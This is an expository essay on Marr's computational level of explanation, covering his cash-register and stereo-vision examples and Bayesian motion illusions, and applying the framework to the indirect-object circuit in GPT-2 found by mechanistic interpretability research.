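# Computational-level explanations of neural networks: what function is computed, and why it is the right one

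## What a computational-level claim says and what it must establish

A computational-level explanation states which function a system computes and why that function is the right one for the problem the system faces. The vision scientist David Marr set out the idea for the study of sight in *Vision* (1982). Cognitive scientists adopted it, and more recently researchers who study the insides of artificial neural networks have too.

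Marr was arguing against two habits of the time. Neuroscientists recorded from single cells and hoped that an understanding of vision would follow. Programmers in artificial intelligence wrote programs that performed a task and treated them as theories of the task. Marr wrote that studying perception through neurons alone is like studying bird flight through feathers alone, because feathers make sense only to someone who knows aerodynamics.

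Marr proposed that understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the register does and why. The register adds, which means it maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7, whether the shop writes its prices in Arabic, binary or Roman numerals. The algorithmic level covers the choice of numerals and the procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a column passes 9. The implementation level covers the physical parts. Different parts can carry out the same algorithm, as when a child with a pencil follows the register's procedure, and different algorithms can compute the same function.

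### Why the register adds

That leaves the "why". A register could multiply the prices, after all. Marr's answer was that four rules, which any shopper would accept, single out addition:

- Zero: buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something.
- Order: the order in which goods reach the cashier does not change the total.
- Grouping: splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not change the total.
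- Refunds: buying an item and then returning it leaves the shopper's spending at zero.

"It is a mathematical theorem that these conditions define the operation of addition," Marr wrote. It isn't. Consider a register that combines two prices like this:

$$x \oplus y = (x^3 + y^3)^{1/3}$$

The four rules do not single out addition, because totalling prices x and y as the cube root of x³ + y³ also satisfies them. If y is zero, the total is x. Swapping x and y does not change the total. Three prices come to the cube root of x³ + y³ + z³ however the shopper groups them, and a refund, entered as −x, cancels x exactly. But two items priced at 1 come to about 1.26 under this formula, and a thousand such items come to 10.

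The rules allow many more operations than Marr thought. Cut the Knot's *What Is Addition?* lists the same properties as the definition of a commutative group, and there are infinitely many commutative groups on the same set of numbers. We can build one by relabelling the prices in any reversible way that leaves zero alone and gives x and −x opposite labels, adding the labels, and then undoing the relabelling. Cubing is one such relabelling. Requiring whole pence would rule it out, because cube roots are not always whole numbers, but other relabellings would remain. One of them swaps 1 with 2 and −1 with −2, and leaves every other number as it was. Two items at 1p then cost 4p and two items at 2p cost 1p, yet all four rules still hold.

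The argument works if we add the rule that raising one price by c raises the total by c. If T(x, y) is the total, the new rule gives the first line below. Setting x to zero and applying the zero rule gives the second.

$$T(x + c,\ y) = T(x, y) + c$$

$$T(c,\ y) = T(0, y) + c = y + c$$

Since c and y can be any prices, T is addition. The derivation doesn't use the rules about order, grouping and refunds, which follow from the result. A critic could object, with some justification, that "raises the total by c" already contains a sum, but the rule only specifies how the total changes when one price changes, and a shopper can check that from two receipts. Other reasonable-sounding rules don't single out addition. For example, the cube-root register also satisfies the rule that switching from pounds to pence must multiply every total by a hundred.

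Marr wanted constraints that are true of the world and strong enough to define the process. That standard is sound, but his example doesn't meet it, because the four shopping rules are true of shopping but too weak to define the process. A normative reason, meaning an argument that this function is the correct one, has to exclude rival functions, and a rival is easy to miss when the favoured function satisfies every condition on the list. Philosophers disagree about what Marr's "why" means, but Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, read it as the question of why the system computes this function and not another.

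### The parts of a language model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights to give high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. The training objective contains no smaller tasks. If a model learns to complete repeated phrases or put dates in order, it does so because the skill helps with prediction. A researcher who describes such a task as the problem the model solves has singled out one part of the larger prediction problem. A computational-level claim must establish, among other things, whether it is legitimate to treat that part as a problem of its own.

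Most language models today are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describe a transformer as a stack of layers that read from and write to a running list of numbers at each token position, the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Every component adds its output to what is already there, so the state after the last layer L is a sum over layers, leaving aside some rescaling:

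$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here h₀ is the numerical code for the input tokens. Because the pieces add up, a researcher can ask what each one contributes.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out one behaviour. The standard small example is induction, in which a model given the sequence A B C A B predicts C. In a two-layer transformer with attention heads and no MLPs, a first-layer head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position holding C also records that B came just before it. At the final B, a second-layer head uses this information to attend to the position holding C, and raises C's probability.

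Researchers test such accounts by patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace a component's activity with its activity on a different prompt, and measure how far the output moves, usually as a change in the gap between the scores of two candidate tokens. Path patching does the same to a single connection. Ablation is cruder and replaces the activity with zero or an average. To measure faithfulness, researchers keep the circuit intact, overwrite everything outside it, and see how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues say that circuits usually account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. Miller and colleagues found that the figure depends on how researchers overwrite the rest of the model, which *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) cites as an obstacle to comparing studies.

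### Three requirements

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* complains that research on these models mixes several kinds of explanation without a clear account of how they differ. Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned website that was last updated in May 2026, tries to supply part of one. It offers no new measurements, only standards for what existing measurements entitle a researcher to conclude, and it is one proposal with no authority beyond its arguments. For Marr's top level, Mechanistic Validity's *Computational Mode* makes three things mandatory:

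1. A specification of the function, with its domain and range, precise enough that a reader could build a lookup table for it without knowing that transformers exist.
2. A normative account of why this function is the correct solution to a genuine subproblem of language modelling, including the features of language that make the subproblem separable from the rest.
3. An error analysis in which the model's failures fall where the problem is ambiguous or ill-defined, and not in arbitrary places.

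The same page has a formal version with three conditions: a function f from inputs X to outputs Y characterises the task; the circuit approximates f across the relevant variation in inputs; and f is the right function to compute, given the structure of language. On this account, only the third condition separates a computational claim from an algorithmic one, since one can describe a procedure without showing that it solves the right problem.

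The two versions don't quite match, because the formal conditions leave out the errors and the list of requirements leaves out the circuit. A companion page, Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity*, is looser still. It counts an algorithmic finding as computational-level once the behaviour also appears across different architectures, and requires neither a reason why the function is right nor an error analysis. Similar behaviour in many architectures is worth knowing about, but it doesn't explain why the function suits the task, since many systems could compute the same unsuitable function.

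Induction is a good test of the stricter list. The specification might be that, for any sequence whose last token has occurred before, the function returns the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. The reason might be that text repeats itself. Names and stock phrases recur, so what followed a token once is likely to follow it again. But this reason supports at least two other functions equally well. One returns the token that has most often followed the last token, and the other finds the longest earlier stretch that matches the recent text and returns the token after it. On A B C A B, all three return C. A normative account would need more specific facts about how text repeats itself to choose between them, because the general fact that it does is no more decisive than the shopping rules were.

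In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) make a similar demand for a specification, but their argument concerns surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in context. Psycholinguists use surprisal to predict how long readers spend on a word. Many take the probabilities from whichever language model fits the reading data best and call the result a computational-level theory. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that such a theory ought to reveal the core properties of the function and the restrictions on its domain, and that an opaque model reveals neither. Their experimental objection is weaker. They found that the final outputs of two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, correlate at 0.92, although the probabilities build up abruptly near the last layers in GPT-2 and gradually across the layers in Pythia. This would not have troubled Marr, because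 the purpose of a separate computational level is to allow for different ways of computing the same function.

### Level inflation

Naming the task is one of several things that often accompany a claim about a circuit but do not establish it at the computational level. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* describes how a researcher names a circuit after a behaviour, and the name is then mistaken for a description of a coherent computation.

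High faithfulness on one set of prompts isn't enough either, because it describes behaviour only on those prompts, while a lookup table for the function has to cover the whole domain. Someone who tested the cube-root register by buying one item at a time would find that it agreed perfectly with an ordinary one. Damage after ablation shows that a part is necessary, which is all that "the model needs this circuit to perform the task" means. This doesn't explain why the model computes that function, just as unplugging a register stops it from adding but doesn't explain why shops add.

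The general error is level inflation, stating a conclusion at a higher level of explanation than the evidence supports. "This head copies tokens" is a claim about a part, "this head carries out a step of induction" is a claim about a procedure, and "this head solves the problem of matching an earlier passage" is a claim about a problem. A researcher can move from one to the next within a paragraph without adding evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V2 — Level–Evidence Match* calls this the most common error in the field. By the project's verdicts, the evidence for one well-known GPT-2 circuit, which identifies indirect objects, supports claims only up to the algorithmic level, while the evidence for another, which predicts a later year, supports claims up to the computational level.

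Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out the assumptions under which its measurements would support a causal conclusion. The papers repeatedly offered faithfulness scores or ablation effects as causal support without stating those assumptions. The ten papers were chosen deliberately, so they may not represent the field, though a further audit of thirty papers by two human coders found a similar pattern. This fault concerns causal claims rather than levels of explanation, but it similarly involves using a measurement suited to one question as evidence for another.

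The field's other checklists would not catch level inflation in computational-level claims. Barez and colleagues propose judging work on attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) has a list for minimal circuits that includes sufficiency, necessity, sparsity, held-out data and stability across random seeds. Because these lists test whether a mechanism is real, a circuit could do well on every item without anyone having asked why its function is the right one.

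Mechanistic Validity guards against inflated claims with the rule that evidence at one level does not count as evidence at a higher level without additional bridging evidence. The bridging evidence between the algorithmic and computational levels is the normative account plus the error analysis. Bridging evidence does seem necessary to establish a computational-level claim, but it goes too far to say that algorithmic findings alone are no evidence for one. Someone who opens an unfamiliar machine and finds a mechanism for carrying digits has learned something about what function it computes, because computing most functions doesn't involve carrying.

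### Errors and ambiguity

The error analysis is the least secure of the three requirements. The best case for it is Marr's example of the Necker cube, a flat line drawing of a wire cube that viewers see alternately in two orientations. Part of the explanation must be a network in the brain with two stable states. But Marr thought few people would accept an explanation that left out the drawing's two perfectly good three-dimensional interpretations. Perception is unstable exactly where the problem of recovering depth from a flat image has two answers, which is some evidence that the visual system is working on that problem.

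Marr treated other failures as clues to the algorithm and left the computational theory standing, because he observed that different algorithms fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. The requirement that errors fall on ambiguous cases is therefore better read as allowing other errors that have a lower-level explanation. Those errors count against the computational claim only if no such explanation turns up. For example, a cash register whose display runs out of digits at 9,999.99 makes all its errors on unambiguous problems, since addition has no ambiguous cases. A strict reading of the requirement would imply that the register's function isn't addition, but the short display explains the errors.

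Whether an input is ambiguous also depends on which function is being computed. Suppose B has been followed once by C and later once by D, and the sequence ends in B. This is a tie if the function is "return the most frequent follower", but the answer is unambiguously D if the function is "return the latest follower". A researcher who chooses the function after seeing the errors can pick one that makes the inputs where they occur ambiguous, so the function has to be specified before the errors are examined.

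In a tie, neither answer is a mistake. A lookup table with one output per input can't record that, so scoring against it counts permissible answers as errors. For tied inputs, the table needs a set of permitted answers or, for a language model, a probability for each answer. The error analysis then has to check whether the model splits its probability between C and D where the table does, and concentrates it on the table's answer where there is only one.

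## Marr's account of stereo vision

The fullest example of a computational-level explanation in Marr's book is the theory of stereo vision he developed with Tomaso Poggio in the 1970s. A person's eyes see the world from slightly different places, so the image of an object falls in a slightly different position in each eye. Vision scientists measure this difference as an angle and call it disparity. It is usually larger for near objects than for far ones, and the brain uses it to judge depth.

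Trigonometry is enough to calculate distance from disparity. Measuring the disparity is harder, because the visual system first has to work out which marks in the two images come from the same spot on a surface. This is called the correspondence problem. People can solve it without first recognising the objects, though recognition would make it easier. The vision researcher Béla Julesz showed this with random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that each look like noise. He made the two images identical except for a patch of dots that he shifted sideways in one. A viewer who sees one image with each eye sees the patch float in front of or behind the rest.

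### Four marks in each eye

Marr illustrated the difficulty with a row of four identical marks. Each eye sees all four, and because the marks look alike, any mark in the left eye's view could match any mark in the right eye's view. That makes 16 possible pairings, of which only 4 are correct. Marr called the other 12 false targets.

The correct answer pairs the marks in order, leftmost with leftmost and so on, and the viewer sees a row at a single distance. Four marks in a line receding from the viewer's nose could produce exactly the same two images. The leftmost mark in one eye would then belong with the rightmost in the other, but nobody sees the marks that way.

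Perhaps the brain matches the whole row first and the individual marks afterwards. Marr thought that it does something of the kind, but he objected that this only names a mechanism: "The real question to ask is Why might something like that work?" Nothing in the two images favours the row over the receding line, so the answer has to come from facts about the world. Marr relied on two:

- A point on a surface is in only one place at a time. A mark in one image should therefore match at most one mark in the other (uniqueness).
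- Matter is cohesive, and the surfaces of objects are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Disparity should therefore change gradually almost everywhere in the image (continuity).

Marr acknowledged that both rules have exceptions. Two marks can line up in one eye's view but appear separate in the other's, and disparity changes abruptly at the edges of objects, though edges take up little of an image. Another rule, compatibility, allows two marks to match only if the same feature of a surface could have produced both.

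Dev's 1975 model got the uniqueness rule slightly wrong. It allowed one match for each direction outward from the viewer, whereas uniqueness allows one match for each eye's line of sight. Dev's rule amounts to assuming that a person looking in any direction sees only one surface, but as Marr pointed out, someone looking into a shallow lake sees both the surface of the water and the bottom.

### Whether the rules fix the answer

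The function Marr proposed takes a pair of images and returns a set of matched marks. The marks have to be things like edges and blobs that correspond to definite places on a surface, because facts about surfaces don't apply to anything else. Raw patterns of brightness are therefore outside the function's domain.

Uniqueness and continuity allow wrong matchings, just as the shopping rules for the cash register allowed rivals to addition. There are 24 ways to pair each of the four marks on the left with a different mark on the right. Of these, only the row satisfies continuity, because it is the only one in which all four pairs have the same disparity. But both rules only forbid certain matches, so matching nothing also satisfies them. So does shifting the matches by one, which pairs three marks in the left eye with the wrong neighbours in the right eye and leaves one mark in each eye without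 a partner.

To exclude these rivals, the function also has to match as many marks as it can. In the foreword to Marr's book, Marr's former student Shimon Ullman lists the number of matches alongside uniqueness and continuity. Shagrir and Bechtel define the function by uniqueness and continuity alone, which isn't quite enough to build a lookup table.

The number of matches also does the work in Marr's own argument that the answer is unique. Imagine that someone sprays black dots at random over a white surface, so that dots fill a fraction v of the positions in each image. At the correct disparity, every dot has a partner. At a wrong disparity, a dot in one image meets a dot in the other only by chance. Over an area of A positions, the expected numbers of matches are:

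$$\text{correct disparity: } vA \qquad\qquad \text{wrong disparity: } v^2A$$

Marr put the lowest workable dot density at roughly 2 per cent. At that density, the correct disparity gives 200 matches across 10,000 positions, and a wrong one gives about 4. He also anticipated the objection that the rules might be true of the world and still not determine the answer. He wrote that showing they do determine it is "precisely what I mean by the computational theory of a process."

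This argument is much better than the one about shopping because it compares the favoured answer with the alternatives and shows how much worse they are. But it depends on the pattern being irregular. In the evenly spaced row, shifting by one mark still matches three marks out of four, and in a long picket fence it would match nearly all of them.

### A world of spiky surfaces

Shagrir and Bechtel imagine a world whose objects have spiky surfaces, so that disparity changes almost everywhere. In that world, there might be no pairing that satisfies continuity. Even if one did, there would be no reason to expect it to join marks that came from the same spot.

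In the example of the four marks, suppose that spikes stood one behind another as often as side by side. A visual system that still favoured smooth pairings would see a row every time and be wrong half the time, even though its neurons and the function they computed had not changed. The function is right because of a fact about the surroundings, which someone who examined only the brain would not find.

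### Rival readings of the "why"

Philosophers disagree about how much of this belongs to the computational level. William Ramsey holds that the level specifies "the cognitive task that we are attempting to explain", and that explanation starts one level down, with how the brain performs the task. Daniel Dennett also took the level to specify a task, and thought "computational" was a misleading name for it. On their reading, the computational theory of stereo vision is the statement that the visual system pairs marks from two images when they come from the same feature of the world. Shagrir and Bechtel object that this reading makes Marr's top level trivial, because scientists often know what task a system performs before they have any computational theory of it.

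Frances Egan reads Marr's computational level as mathematics. The theory specifies the function, and it doesn't matter to the theory that the inputs represent light. For example, the retina applies a certain filter to an array of values. Egan calls the further statement that this helps to detect edges a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability that psychologists wanted to explain. On this reading, the theory of stereo vision includes the pairing function but not the cohesiveness of matter.

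In the encyclopedia article *Vision*, however, Egan treats discovering general constraints on how the world is structured as a crucial first step towards a theory. Egan's example is Ullman's proof that three views of four points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine the shape of a rigid body. A visual system that assumes rigidity can recover shape from very little information, but it will probably misjudge the shape of a moving lump of jelly. Egan therefore agrees with Shagrir and Bechtel that theorists need facts about the environment to find the function, but they disagree about whether those facts still explain anything once theorists have found it.

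Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver, in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience* (2011), treat an analysis of what a cognitive system does as a sketch of a mechanism, which becomes a full mechanistic explanation when scientists fill in the missing structure. David Kaplan and Craver add that a model explains only if its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. By that standard, the pairing function is a sketch that neuroscientists have yet to complete. Shagrir and Bechtel object that sketches describe the inside of a mechanism, while a computational theory relates the mechanism to its environment. The smoothness of surfaces is a fact about the environment, so filling in the brain's parts would never supply it.

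Shagrir and Bechtel themselves think the computational level needs both a mathematical function and a reason drawn from the environment. Shagrir had earlier given a stricter account of the reason in *Marr on computational-level theories* (2010), where the explanation has to show that relations between the cells that represent things resemble mathematical relations between the things themselves. In the standard example, edge detection, light changes sharply at the boundaries of objects, and cells early in the visual system compute where the brightness of the image changes sharply.

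These readings set different standards for a computational-level claim about a neural network. Ramsey's reading requires a researcher only to name the task. Egan's requires an exact function, and Shagrir and Bechtel's also requires a fact about the network's data that makes the function suitable. Only Shagrir and Bechtel's reading explains what goes wrong in the spiky world, which is a good reason to prefer it.

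The reason a function is the right one need not show that it is the best possible one. Marr had hoped for theories proving that a computation is optimal in some sense or guaranteed to work. Shagrir and Bechtel ask for less, because organisms with limited resources rely on shortcuts, which work as well as they do by exploiting real relations between cues and outcomes. Marr's description of the housefly is an example. The fly pursues small moving patches using a rule whose built-in settings suit another fly a few inches away. It sometimes wastes energy chasing a falling leaf or a distant elephant, but it can tolerate that waste.

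The weaker standard is realistic, but many different shortcuts exploit some real relation, so a reason of this kind often supports several functions equally well. Critics can also suspect the theorist of inventing the reason afterwards. The theorist then has to rely more on the pattern of errors to show which function is computed.

### Errors as evidence

Countless wire figures would produce the same image as the drawing of the Necker cube, because each corner could lie at any depth along the line of sight. Only two of these figures are cubes, and the rest are lopsided. Marr said the drawing has two plausible interpretations, but this is true only for a viewer who already favours regular shapes. People flip between those two, which is therefore evidence about the assumptions they bring to the problem as well as about the problem itself.

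Like the cube, a stereogram can be ambiguous. Julesz and Chang made one with a centre that viewers could match in several ways. Viewers usually saw the match with the smallest disparity. But when the experimenters gave 6 per cent of the dots an unambiguous partner, the rest of the pattern appeared at the depth of those dots, nearer in one half of the picture and farther in the other. Continuity would lead one to expect this, since each uncertain match should have a disparity similar to that of its neighbours.

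Marr used other failures to reject a stereo-matching algorithm that he and Poggio had published in 1976. The algorithm is a network with a small processor for every possible match. Processors on the same line of sight inhibit one another, which enforces uniqueness, and neighbouring processors at the same disparity excite one another, which enforces continuity. The network starts with every possible match switched on, including false targets, and updates itself until it settles. On one stereogram with dots in half the positions, it found the hidden shape, a set of stepped layers, after 14 rounds of updates.

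The 1976 algorithm solved the problem, but not in the way people do. It does not need eye movements, whereas people who keep their eyes still can combine the two images only over a narrow range of disparities and see very little depth. People can also combine a sharp image with a badly blurred one, and some can combine two images when one is 15 per cent larger than the other. All of this would be difficult to explain with an algorithm of this kind.

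Marr and Poggio's replacement, published in 1979, begins with coarse versions of the two images. These contain few features and therefore few false targets, so the search for each feature's match can cover a wide range. The rough answer guides eye movements that bring the images closer to alignment, and the search then repeats with finer detail over a shorter range. If this is right, people should be able to combine larger disparities when the features are coarser. This prediction was risky because experimenters measure the coarseness of the visual system's filters with one eye and the range of disparities with two. Marr could cite only suggestive evidence for it.

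Marr was nearly right when he wrote that the computational theory had stayed the same and only the algorithms had changed. Oliver Braddick made stereograms in which each dot in one image has two possible partners in the other, and people see two planes, one behind the other, which breaks the uniqueness rule. The 1976 network is designed to keep only one of the two matches, while the 1979 algorithm accepts both. The algorithms therefore give different outputs for some inputs, so they compute different functions if a function is defined strictly by its output for each input.

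Marr's explanation was that two real surfaces practically never produce such images, which may be why no internal check for uniqueness evolved. The disagreement goes away if we limit the domain to images of ordinary scenes. So whether Braddick's viewers made an error depends on the domain, and a researcher who leaves the domain vague can always exclude the cases that don't fit later.

Marr compared his separation of theory from algorithm with Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is roughly what speakers know about the structure of their language, and performance is what they do when they speak, which includes breaking off in the middle of a sentence. Nobody takes an unfinished sentence as evidence against a theory of English grammar. Terry Winograd had criticised Chomsky's theory because it could not run on a computer, and Marr replied that finding an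 algorithm was a separate job. (Marr also called Chomsky's grammar "a true computational theory" while describing it as solely about what the structure of a sentence should be. That is awkward for those who think he always required a "why".)

A theorist could misuse this comparison by blaming the algorithm for every error that doesn't fit the theory. The 1979 algorithm was a respectable explanation of people's failures because it made separate predictions that could have turned out false.

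### Motion illusions as best guesses

The Necker cube and the Julesz and Chang stereogram each have more than one acceptable interpretation, so nothing people see in them is a mistake. Unclear input can also lead to real mistakes, and a computational theory can sometimes predict which ones. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) argued this for the speed and direction of moving shapes in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*.

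Someone who watches a short stretch of a moving edge can tell only how fast it moves at right angles to itself, because sliding along its own length changes nothing visible. Many velocities fit what the viewer sees, so the visual system has to combine several edges, and it sometimes gets the motion wrong. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both. One existing rule, which finds the single velocity that fits every edge, predicted the correct percepts, and another, which averages the velocities of the edges, predicted the mistaken ones. A theorist could fit the data by switching between the rules, but had no principled way to say when to switch.

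Weiss and colleagues replaced the two rules with two assumptions: the eye's measurements are noisy, and slow motion is more common than fast. They combined the assumptions using Bayes' rule:

$$P(v \mid \text{image}) \;\propto\; P(v)\prod_i P(\text{image at } i \mid v)$$

Here v is a velocity, and the product runs over the places in the image that move together. P(v) is the prior, the probability of each velocity before any evidence comes in, which they took to be a bell curve centred on zero. The model's estimate is the most probable velocity. For a striped pattern drifting at right angles to its stripes, and leaving aside the random error in any one measurement, their solution reduces to:

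$$\hat v \;=\; v\,\frac{c^2 S}{c^2 S + (\sigma/\sigma_p)^2}$$

Here v is the true speed, c is the contrast, σ is the size of the noise, σₚ is the width of the prior, and S depends on how steeply the brightness of the pattern varies. At high contrast the estimate is close to the true speed, and it shrinks towards zero as the contrast falls. If the estimate is half the true speed at some contrast, halving the contrast reduces it to a fifth of the true speed. People do see low-contrast patterns as slower, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

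A similar explanation applies to the rhombus. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so together they rule out few velocities. At low contrast, this evidence is too weak to overcome the prior preference for slow motion, which favors the diagonal velocity because it is slower than the true one. The edges of a fat rhombus point in quite different directions, so the prior has much less effect.

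Errors provide stronger evidence here than in the case of the Necker cube, because the theory predicts the direction of each mistake and the conditions that make it worse. The theory also leaves little room for adjustment, since its only free parameter is the ratio of σ to σₚ. Weiss and colleagues set this ratio by hand for each experiment, but the model would not predict, at any setting, that people judge thin rhombuses more accurately than fat ones, or faint ones more accurately than clear ones. However, the simple model gets the exact relation between contrast and perceived speed wrong, and it covers only shapes that move without turning or changing form.

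*Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* notes that "optimal" here describes only how the theory combines evidence with the prior, not the prior itself. A visual system that combined its evidence perfectly with a false belief about speeds would satisfy the same mathematics. Weiss and colleagues admitted that they had no direct evidence for their prior.

Rideaux and Welchman (2020), in *But Still It Moves*, explained the same errors differently. They trained a small neural network to judge the speed and direction of moving photographs, using equal numbers of examples at each of eight speeds, so it could not learn that slow motion is more common. The network still judged faint patterns to be slower and a thin, faint rhombus to be moving diagonally.

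The network had learned a link between speed and contrast. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similarly bright, so a slowly moving picture changes little from frame to frame and a fast one changes more. Low contrast, measured across both space and time, is therefore a sign of slow movement. When Rideaux and Welchman reversed this relation in the training examples, the network estimated higher speeds for low-contrast patterns. When they kept the relation and trained a network mostly on fast motion, it still estimated low speeds for those patterns.

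Both explanations predict the same effect of contrast, so more experiments on contrast alone would do little to distinguish them. Rideaux and Welchman looked for a case where the predictions differ. They asked eight people to compare the speeds of moving patterns, and made the task harder either by lowering the contrast of one pattern or by making its speed fluctuate. Fluctuation made people's judgments less certain than low contrast did, so a general preference for slow motion should have biased those judgments more. Yet only low contrast reliably biased judgments towards slower speeds.

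Eight people is a small sample, and a defender of the slow-motion prior could reply that a fluctuating speed is different from a noisy measurement of a steady one. But other results also weaken the case for the prior. People underestimate the speed of a cloud of dots when fewer of the dots move together. A slow-motion prior could explain this, but *Exploring and explaining properties of motion processing in biological brains* describes a related network that makes the same mistake simply because it pools the coherent dots with the random ones. *Failure to replicate the Aubert-Fleischl effect* tested the idea that people judge an object's speed less precisely when they follow it with their eyes. If they do, a slow-motion prior should make the object look slower, but the study's 50 participants showed no large difference.

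Rideaux and Welchman accept that their account can take a Bayesian form, with knowledge about images in place of knowledge about speeds. The debate is therefore mostly about why the computation is the right one. Weiss and colleagues had suggested estimating the prior from real-world motion. In *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes*, Salisbury, Palmer and Rieke (2025) tracked points in films of natural scenes and found that very fast movements were more common than a bell curve predicts. A prior fitted to these scenes should therefore reduce the perceived speed of fast objects less than the 2002 model does. Such measurements can correct the shape of the prior, but testing whether people use one requires experiments like the one with fluctuating speeds, where the rival explanations predict different mistakes.

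## Identifying the indirect object in GPT-2

Marr started with the problem of stereo vision and then looked for an algorithm. Researchers studying language models have mostly worked in the opposite order. They notice a behaviour, trace the parts of the network that produce it, and only then ask what problem those parts solve. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights that OpenAI released in 2019. Other researchers have been testing their account ever since.

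GPT-2 small can supply the name that completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Most readers expect "Mary". John is the subject of the final clause, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Over 100,000 such prompts, the model scored the recipient's name above the subject's 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average gap between the two scores was 3.56. The scores are logits, which the model exponentiates to turn them into probabilities, so a gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

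### Twenty-six attention heads

According to Wang and colleagues, the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They attributed this procedure to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | What they do on these prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each position which token came before |
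| Duplicate token | 3 | Link the second "John" to the first |
| Induction | 4 | Make the same link through the token after the first "John" |
| Subject inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

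They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, which they introduced in the same paper. They replaced a head's activity with its activity on a copy of the prompt that had three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. If this shrank the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John", the head had contributed to the choice of name.

To check that the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

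The subject-inhibition heads carry one signal for which name to avoid and another for where that name first appeared in the sentence. Wang and colleagues altered each signal separately. The gap was still 2.45 when they changed the name signal to an unrelated name, but it was −0.99 when they changed only the position signal, which means the model favoured "John". So the heads mostly steer the name movers away from a position in the sentence, and "discard any name that occurs twice" describes this only loosely.

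Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit as a whole. To test faithfulness, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activity on the three-name prompts, and the circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the gap. To test completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The results stayed close when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a search for the heads whose removal made the results differ most found sets that left them 3.09 apart, almost as much as the original gap, so the whole model can use parts that the circuit lacks. To test minimality, they checked whether each head in the circuit was needed, and found that every head contributed at least 1 per cent of the original gap once certain others were removed.

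Faithfulness was a poor guide to which circuit was better. A simpler circuit with 13 of the heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's gap, while the full circuit missed by 0.46. The simpler circuit's weakness appeared only when the experimenters removed further heads, which shrank the circuit's gap much more than the whole model's. When they removed all three name movers from the model, for example, its gap shrank by just 5 per cent because the backup heads took over.

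The 87 per cent figure also depends on the method. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* cites a figure below 50 per cent from Miller and colleagues, who overwrote the rest of the model differently. The 26 heads also rely on the MLPs, all of which Wang and colleagues left running but did not study. The model cannot do the task if it loses every MLP after the first layer.

### Three rules that fit the same prompts

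A computational-level claim needs a function, and Wang and colleagues describe two without distinguishing them. In their introduction, the right answer is whichever name isn't the subject of the last clause. In their three-step procedure, it is whichever name occurs only once. A third possibility is whichever name the text didn't mention last. The three rules agree on the standard prompt but not on some others:

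| Text after "John and Mary went to the store." | Name that occurs once | Name that isn't the subject | Name not mentioned last |
|---|---|---|---|
| John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to | no answer | Mary | Mary |
| John thanked Mary and gave a drink to | no answer | Mary | John |

The prompts that Wang and colleagues used to find the circuit cannot distinguish between these rules. They built the prompts from 15 templates, each with the opening names in either order, and 100 single-token English first names. Every prompt has exactly two people, mentions the subject twice and the recipient once, and stops at the word "to". High faithfulness on these prompts therefore supports all three rules equally.

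Any reason to prefer one rule over the others has to come from facts about English. Mechanistic Validity drafts a computational-level claim for this circuit, which says that the model solves one part of coreference, the problem of working out which words refer to which people. It justifies the claim on the grounds that the verb and the people already mentioned make indirect objects predictable. That is true, but it would justify any rule that predicts well, including all three in the table.

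A narrower fact about English gives a better explanation. When John gives something to himself, speakers say "himself", so a writer who puts "John" after "John gave a drink to" normally means a second John. The subject's name is almost always the wrong guess, however often the text has mentioned the other person. This favours the rule that excludes the subject. The other two rules give the right answer only because the subject in these templates happens to be the person mentioned twice and last.

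### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues tested the second kind of prompt in the table, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the drink. GPT-2 small then favoured the subject 23.4 per cent of the time, and the average gap fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Extra length wasn't the cause, because when the added sentence mentioned the subject instead, the model favoured the subject only 0.4 per cent of the time.

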